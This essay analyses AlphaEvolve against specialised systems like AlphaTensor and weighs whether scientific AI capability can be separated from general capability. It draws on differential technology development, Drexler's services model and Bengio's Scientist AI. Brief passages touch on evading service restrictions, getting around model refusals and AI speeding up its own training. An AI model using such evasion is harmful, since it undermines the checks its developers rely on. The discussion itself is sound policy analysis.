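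Davis doubts that AlphaEvolve's mathematical records matter as much as the publicity suggested. Of the 13 problems on which he counts an improvement, seven are in elementary geometry, five in real analysis and one in combinatorics. He compares AlphaEvolve's kissing number record with earlier work by Mikhail Ganzhinov, who found improved values in 10, 11 and 14 dimensions by studying geometric symmetries. The 11-dimensional case takes up one paragraph of Ganzhinov's 26-page paper. Davis stresses that he isn't a mathematician, but he thinks this sort of theory is more likely to lead to further results than AlphaEvolve's more arbitrary search.

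Some of his other objections are weaker now. He doubted the practical value of the 48-multiplication scheme because it needed complex numbers, but Dumas and colleagues soon removed that requirement. He also wrote that there was "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics. Google has since reported that AlphaEvolve improved a sequencing program, which now makes fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. That is a scientific use, though the result is Google's own and the task was still to improve code that a computer could score.

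The more lasting objection is that AlphaEvolve needs a computed score. Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford, told Scientific American that AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to a "narrow slice" of tasks. Krenn expects that slice to include any task with concrete measures or a good simulation, such as designing microscopes and telescopes.

*AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, September 2025) still described language models' successes in mathematical discovery as "relatively few". All three authors worked at Google, so they had no obvious reason to play the successes down. The Ramsey bounds, the Erdős proofs and OpenAI's results from Astra all came later, so the description is now out of date.

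### Did DeepMind call AlphaTensor a dead end?

Davis says in a 2025 note, without giving a source, that DeepMind "has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end" and couldn't extend it beyond its original matrix multiplication problems. If that were right, it would be strong evidence for absorption, because the developers of the specialised system would have given up on it.

The most likely source is Davis's own review of FunSearch from January 2024, in which he asked whether DeepMind had tried reinforcement learning on FunSearch's problems. Davis quotes an email of 18 December 2023 from Alhussein Fawzi, who led the AlphaTensor paper. Fawzi wrote that the team had first tried a reinforcement-learning approach that searched for the constructions directly, but it "didn't look promising" and scaled badly to large problems. The team hadn't tried reinforcement learning on functions, but he thought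 that would be an interesting next step.

The review also quotes Bernardino Romera-Paredes, who worked on both AlphaTensor and FunSearch. He had told MIT Technology Review that "AlphaTensor is great at matrix multiplication, but basically nothing else."

Fawzi was describing an early experiment on other problems, and Romera-Paredes was describing how narrow AlphaTensor was. Neither called AlphaTensor a dead end. Davis appears to have used "conceded" to summarise their remarks.

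Davis's claim that DeepMind couldn't extend AlphaTensor is wrong. The original paper applied it to skew-symmetric matrices and the Fourier transform, and AlphaTensor-Quantum appeared in 2024, the year before Davis's note. *Lean-QuantumAlg* gives AlphaTensor-Quantum's full author list, which includes both Fawzi and Romera-Paredes. A weaker version of the claim holds up, because every extension was to another tensor problem.

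### How DeepMind explains the change

In its announcement of AlphaTensor, DeepMind (2022) called the paper a "stepping stone" towards using AI on the most fundamental problems in science. Google DeepMind (2025) later described AlphaEvolve's 4×4 result as a significant advance over AlphaTensor.

Kohli, who set up DeepMind's AI for Science programme, says in the Sequoia interview that after AlphaTensor the team wanted both better results and solutions that people could interpret. He says this led the team to search for programs with language models, starting with FunSearch.

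Kohli allows that a reinforcement-learning agent "might get better results" at scheduling jobs in a data centre, while Novikov and colleagues say in the AlphaEvolve paper that AlphaEvolve's code performed better. He may have been speaking hypothetically, but the code's readability would then have been a reason to switch to it even if it performed somewhat worse. Readability is a reason to prefer code as the output, and only indirectly a reason to prefer a general model.

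Fawzi wrote in an email that direct search also had trouble with large objects, a technical reason that Kohli does not mention. The two accounts are compatible, since searching for short programs helps with both problems.

DeepMind still develops specialised systems in other fields. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) includes "developing bespoke tools" in the strategy for the hardest scientific problems, although Kohli also expects a move towards agents that propose hypotheses. His examples include GNoME, a network trained on known materials to predict which new ones are stable, and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. These systems predict facts about nature from large collections of data. A general model can't get such facts by writing programs unless something can reliably score the results, and a specialised predictor could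 help with that scoring.

### Technical superiority, cheaper reuse or company strategy

If general models are technically superior, they should outperform a specialised system on its own problem with the same resources. Fawzi's early experiment and the 48-multiplication scheme both suggest that they do, but neither is a controlled test. Fawzi's team replaced a trained network with a language model and, at the same time, switched from building objects directly to writing programs. In the 48-multiplication case, AlphaEvolve could use complex numbers and halves, which AlphaTensor's rules excluded. TTT-Discover has since come close to the experiment Fawzi said his team hadn't tried, using reinforcement learning to train a model that writes programs. Its results suggest that researchers didn't entirely have to choose between training and a general model.

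Kohli also told Scientific American that AlphaEvolve takes less computing power to run than AlphaTensor. The article gives no figures.

Ease of reuse would explain the shift to general models even if AlphaTensor were better at its own problem. Suppose a specialised system takes a team a year to build for each kind of problem, while AlphaEvolve takes a few days and gets slightly worse results. A laboratory with one very valuable problem might still build the specialised system, but a laboratory with 50 problems almost certainly wouldn't. Google is in an especially good position to reuse a general model because it already trains Gemini for other products.

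Company strategy probably also played a part. Google sells Gemini and AlphaEvolve, so each discovery also advertises its products. But strategy can't be the whole explanation, because groups with no stake in Gemini made the same change. ShinkaEvolve comes from Sakana AI, and TTT-Discover uses an open model from OpenAI. *Reducing T gates in product formulas with agent loops* (2026) also cites several projects that use agents to improve quantum circuits, though it notes that the ones for quantum simulation have been limited to individual molecules.

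The explanation that best fits the evidence is that general models are easier to reuse on new problems. This would account for why so many groups switched to them, even if general models don't perform better on any particular problem. It also explains why researchers who care about only one problem, such as matrix multiplication, still write their own search programs.

### What a fair comparison would need

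Tests with matched budgets have mostly compared one language-model framework with another. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source evolutionary system, reports better results than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under the same conditions. The system also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine, but AlphaEvolve's budget for those results is unknown. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both use general models, so the matched comparison can't show how a specialised learner would have done.

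A better test would compare an updated AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve, a flip-graph search and repeated sampling from AlphaEvolve's own model on the same tensor problems, with the same permitted coefficients and the same hints. The researchers would record computing time, including training and failed runs, separately from the hours specialists spent on preparation. Some of the tensors should come from little-studied operations, because Gemini's training data probably includes Strassen's scheme and its successors.

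If AlphaEvolve did better on most of the problems with equal computing, even without counting the specialists' hours, that would be good evidence that it is technically superior. If AlphaTensor did better but took months to prepare, DeepMind's choice would be better explained by AlphaEvolve being easier to reuse. If AlphaTensor did better even after counting the preparation, the choice would look more like strategy. If the flip-graph search did best, that would suggest that neither kind of learning was worth the effort on these problems. Comparing AlphaEvolve with repeated sampling would show how much its evolutionary search contributed.

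Gemini's training is the hardest cost to assign. Charging all of it to one matrix problem would make AlphaEvolve absurdly expensive, but leaving it out treats a model that few organisations could build as free. Google can reasonably leave most of it out because the model already exists. A university would count the price of each call to the model, as well as the risk, raised by Frieder in 2025, that DeepMind could change or withdraw a system the university's researchers had come to rely on.

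## Whether scientific capability can be kept apart from general capability

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used the term "differential technological development" for trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought people probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence how quickly it developed and which technologies came before it. In biology, for example, he wanted to promote research on vaccines and antiviral drugs and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

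Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for governments and research funders. Their starting example is low-emission technology, which reduces the harm from burning fossil fuels. The team's online summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes four kinds of technology:

- Risk-increasing technologies do gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe.
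- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without changing the risky technology.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk.

A system that could only discover algorithms would be a substitute for more general models. To someone who considers general models risky, AlphaTensor is a safer alternative to AlphaEvolve, roughly as a wind farm is to a coal plant. The substitute would have to provide similar benefits, and people would have to be able to improve it without also improving models that write code, plan and act. Sandbrink and colleagues add that someone must be able to foresee a technology's effects and to speed up or delay its arrival. They think both are sometimes possible.

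Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that it is often unclear which technologies reduce risk. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would agree today, although he finds it at least plausible that protective technology will need superintelligence.

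AlphaEvolve is just as hard to classify. In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues list safety measures for frontier AI models and cryptography for user privacy among its uses, but also rapid progress on the building blocks of neural networks.

Even a narrow system can speed up general AI through what it discovers. AlphaTensor could only decompose tensors, but those decompositions gave algorithms for matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in training a language model. The team also tuned some of the algorithms for Google's AI chips. Faster matrix multiplication helps with both weather forecasts and chatbots. A policy based only on how narrow the discovery system was would miss this effect.

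Separating scientific capability from general capability in AlphaEvolve could mean using the algorithms it finds without the model, offering its search without the model's other abilities, or building a model that is good at discovery and little else.

### Using the algorithm without the model

The algorithms AlphaEvolve finds can run without it. The formula that ranks machines in Google's data centres is a few lines of arithmetic and would work just as well if Google switched off every Gemini model. The 48-multiplication scheme is a list of coefficients that anyone can copy. A country that banned general models could therefore keep using every published algorithm already discovered with them.

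It would get no new discoveries from these algorithms, though. Many of them suit particular tasks and chips, and when those change, someone has to redo the work by hand or run another search. This separation is real and takes almost no resources, but it applies only to using algorithms, not to finding them.

### Restricting the discovery service

AlphaEvolve's customers get only part of what Gemini can do. Google Cloud warns that the service is not a general coding assistant and will not turn a plain-language description into a first working program. Google also prohibits some tasks, such as breaking encryption.

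Such prohibitions are hard to enforce because customers run their own evaluators. Google receives the problem description, the programs and the scores, but it can't see how the customer calculates the scores. AlphaEvolve can optimise a list of numbers without information about what they represent, so a customer could hide a prohibited purpose. Google could probably recognise an attack on a cipher from the code, but it might not recognise a harmful physical design that the customer had reduced to a list of numbers.

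A provider could close this gap by running the evaluators itself and accepting only approved ones, such as those for packing, scheduling and matrix multiplication. But then most customers couldn't use AlphaEvolve for their own problems, which is the main reason to buy it.

The search framework is also easy to copy. Anyone can combine OpenEvolve with a model whose weights are public, and on some problems asking a model the same question many times works about as well. Restrictions on Google's service apply to its customers, but not to people who run their own search or to Google's own use of Gemini.

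### Separating the model's coding skill

Coding skill is much harder to isolate. Novikov and colleagues write that the model's main job in AlphaEvolve is to absorb information about earlier programs and propose new and varied ways to improve them. A model that can do this for a numerical solver can also do it for a shopping site, a piece of malware or the program that trains its successor. Developers can train a model to refuse some of these requests, but the model keeps the underlying skill, and people can sometimes get around the refusals.

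A model trained only on code would probably know less about biology or politics than Gemini does, but it could still write software, including software for AI research. That ability is the part of general capability that matters most for feedback. Novikov and colleagues describe FunSearch's models as trained only on code, although one of them, Codey, was built on PaLM 2, a general language model.

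Algorithm discovery with language models depends on general coding skill, but it may not need very much of it. Codey was enough for FunSearch's cap sets in 2023, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single problem slightly beat AlphaEvolve's first result on that problem. So some results don't depend on having the best model available.

### Feedback into Gemini

AlphaEvolve draws on general capability and could also improve it. Google has reported several ways this might happen, some with much more evidence than others.

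| Route | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tile sizes for a matrix kernel | 1 per cent less time to train Gemini | In use |
| Placing jobs in data centres | 0.7 per cent of computing resources recovered | In use |
| Designing AI chips | Regular use, with no overall figure | In use |
| Attention kernel in a widely used model | 32 per cent faster | Demonstrated, with no reported use |
| Neural-network building blocks and synthetic data | Listed as applications, with no figures | Reported |
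| Training Gemini on the results of AlphaEvolve's searches | None | Proposed |

The first row is the clearest case of an AI system speeding up its own model's training, but the saving is small. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, or about 17 years at one every three months. This isn't a forecast, because several teams can look for savings at once and some savings will be larger. Shorter training makes Gemini cheaper to produce but no better at proposing programs. The next AlphaEvolve would improve only if Google put the saved computing into a stronger model, or the saved engineering time into better research.

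In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took months.

Distillation could have a larger effect. A model produces better programs through a long search than when asked once, and distillation would train the next model to write programs that good in fewer attempts. Novikov and colleagues call this a natural next step to consider and think it would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. They report no experiment and don't describe how they would do it.

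AlphaDev's network learned from its own tree search, but it improved only at writing assembly code because it could do nothing else. If Google similarly trained Gemini on AlphaEvolve's successful edits, Gemini might get better at programming in general, or it might just learn the answers to a few hundred problems. To find out, Google would have to test the newly trained model on discovery problems and ordinary programming tasks that were not in the training data.

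TTT-Discover comes closest to a test, since it trains a general model using an evaluator's scores. But it trains the model on one problem at a time, so it can't show whether training on many problems would make the model better at programming.

The automatic evaluators may matter more than any single discovery. Novikov and colleagues expect AlphaEvolve's successes to encourage people to set up more problems with reliable automatic scoring. Reinforcement learning also needs scores that no person has to assign, so anyone who builds a library of scientific problems for a narrow discovery system is also building training material for general models, unless they keep it private.

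### Relying on narrow methods

The case for separating scientific capability from general capability is strong for problems that people can state precisely. Flip-graph searches for small matrices and Ullrich and Hack's enumeration of short sorting programs both need far less computing than DeepMind's specialised learners did. Neither method contains a language model or can be used for planning or persuasion. For these problems, low-risk substitutes already exist and often work better than the systems they would replace.

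Computing power doesn't limit hand-built search, but it can limit narrow learning systems such as AlphaTensor, which trained for a week on a large cluster. Specialists' time is a bigger constraint. AlphaEvolve also needs specialists, but a small team used it to try 67 mathematical problems, most of which nobody would have built a dedicated system for.

Governments and charities could pay for some of this missing breadth. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest using the approach to set priorities for research funding, which wouldn't require a ban. A funder could support exact solvers, searches such as flip graphs, and the people who know how to adapt them to new problems. This would probably be good value in fields with a few very important problems, such as cryptography or quantum error correction. It would do much less for a company with hundreds of small scheduling and forecasting problems.

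However, choosing narrow methods for algorithm discovery would barely slow general AI. Google trains Gemini for search, office software, programming and many other products, and would keep doing so without AlphaEvolve. A government that wanted to slow general models would have to act on those models directly. Narrow methods are more useful as a backup, since research that relied entirely on general models would stop if a government restricted them.

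### Reusing existing models

Separation could also mean no longer improving general models while still using existing ones. AlphaEvolve's 2025 results required nothing stronger than Gemini 2.0, which newer models have long since surpassed. People can also get more from the same model by setting up problems better, as Gideoni and colleagues did with their problem about Fourier transforms.

This is the cheapest option, because someone has already paid for the training, and it keeps nearly all of AlphaEvolve's breadth. It allows discovery without further advances in general capability, but the old model still has its existing general capability, including the ability to write malware.

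Competition is the main difficulty with freezing the underlying model. In packing irregular pieces, beating the best human program required a change of model. A company that kept an old model would lose such gains to its rivals. Google Cloud regularly changes the default model that AlphaEvolve uses. A freeze would probably last only if it applied to every major developer, and governments would have to be able to check that.

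On other tasks, such as bin packing, the pressure to upgrade is weaker, because newer models alone have brought little improvement.

### Science without agents

Other proposals would keep general scientific ability but remove the parts that plan and act. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that researchers had too often imagined advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. He suggests looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what tasks those systems perform. He thinks AI could eventually do everything people do through a growing collection of services, each with a limited job. Some services might be agents, but *Comprehensive AI services* quotes him as denying that agents are "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

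AlphaEvolve in 2025 fit this description fairly well, even though Google called it a coding agent. The model only answered prompts, while ordinary code ran the search and the user set the goal.

Drexler doesn't propose to stop general capability from growing. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he expects the automation of AI research to lead to "recursive technology improvement", and he treats the automated development of new services as a form of general intelligence. His account thus predicts feedback like that from AlphaEvolve to Gemini, but he hopes to avoid the need to put all these abilities into one system with its own long-term goals. Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he thought the abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.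 One difference is that many services now share the same general model.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations without acting on the world. One part would generate theories to account for data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, or to judge whether an AI agent's planned action was too dangerous.

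For algorithm discovery, such a system might predict which candidate programs were worth running. People would still need a loop that proposes programs, tests them and builds on the best, and that loop pursues a goal even if the model inside it has none. The goal here is narrow and easy to inspect, so the arrangement could be reasonably safe. But the system would need broad knowledge to explain data from many sciences, so the proposal would separate scientific ability from agency while leaving it closely tied to general knowledge and reasoning. It would also require training a new kind of model, at an unknown cost.

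A developer who avoided agents would have missed the recent gains in bin packing that came from letting models run their own experiments, and probably much of the saving in Google's quantum circuits.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how competitors rush to deploy a risky technology because they know others may reap the benefits if they hold back. The paper examines how this danger depends on the trade-off between safety and performance. In algorithm discovery, that trade-off varies widely. The narrow method is among the best for small matrices modulo 2, so using it there sacrifices no performance, but a firm with many different problems would lose a lot by relying on it.

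Commercial pressure can change too. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He says public opposition seems to have raised costs enough to stop or delay some technologies with large commercial potential, such as nuclear power. Opposition to general AI could have a similar effect, but it would have to raise the cost of a technology that companies already use for far more than scientific discovery.

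### Sciences that depend on measurements

Looking only at algorithm discovery may lead readers to overestimate how hard it is to separate scientific capability from general capability in other fields. The candidates in algorithm discovery are programs, so proposing them takes the same skill that makes a general model useful to programmers. AlphaFold did not need that skill because it could learn from protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Where such data exist, a narrow system can be a better and safer scientific tool than a general one.

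General models have helped to improve some of these narrow systems. Novikov and colleagues report in their May 2026 update that AlphaEvolve raised the accuracy of Google's models for predicting the risk of natural disasters by 5 per cent across 20 categories. Schrödinger, a company that makes chemistry and drug-discovery software, used AlphaEvolve to speed up machine-learned force fields about fourfold. These models estimate the forces between atoms so that researchers can simulate how molecules behave. Like the data-centre formula, the improved models can run without Gemini, even though Gemini helped to find the improvements.

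These applications still depended on measurements or trusted simulations that AlphaEvolve couldn't supply. Searching through programs can't reveal a property of a material that no one has measured. A matrix multiplication scheme stays correct once it has been checked, but a model that scores well on past floods may do badly on future ones if the climate changes.

In laboratory science, the cost of testing could make general ability more valuable. FunSearch could test two million programs for at most about $1,400. If each candidate needed a laboratory test costing $100, the same search would cost $200 million. A system that needed only a thousand candidates would cut this to $100,000, but it would have to make much better guesses, perhaps by reading the literature and reasoning about why earlier tests failed. Novikov and colleagues suggest combining AlphaEvolve with systems that assess ideas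 in ordinary language before anyone turns them into code. That would make the discovery system more general.

How much general capability scientific work needs probably differs between sciences. Predicting protein structures suited a specialised network, but choosing the next experiment in a field with little data may take broad knowledge and planning. AlphaEvolve's record offers little guidance on either, because nearly all of its problems had an easy and reliable way to score a program.
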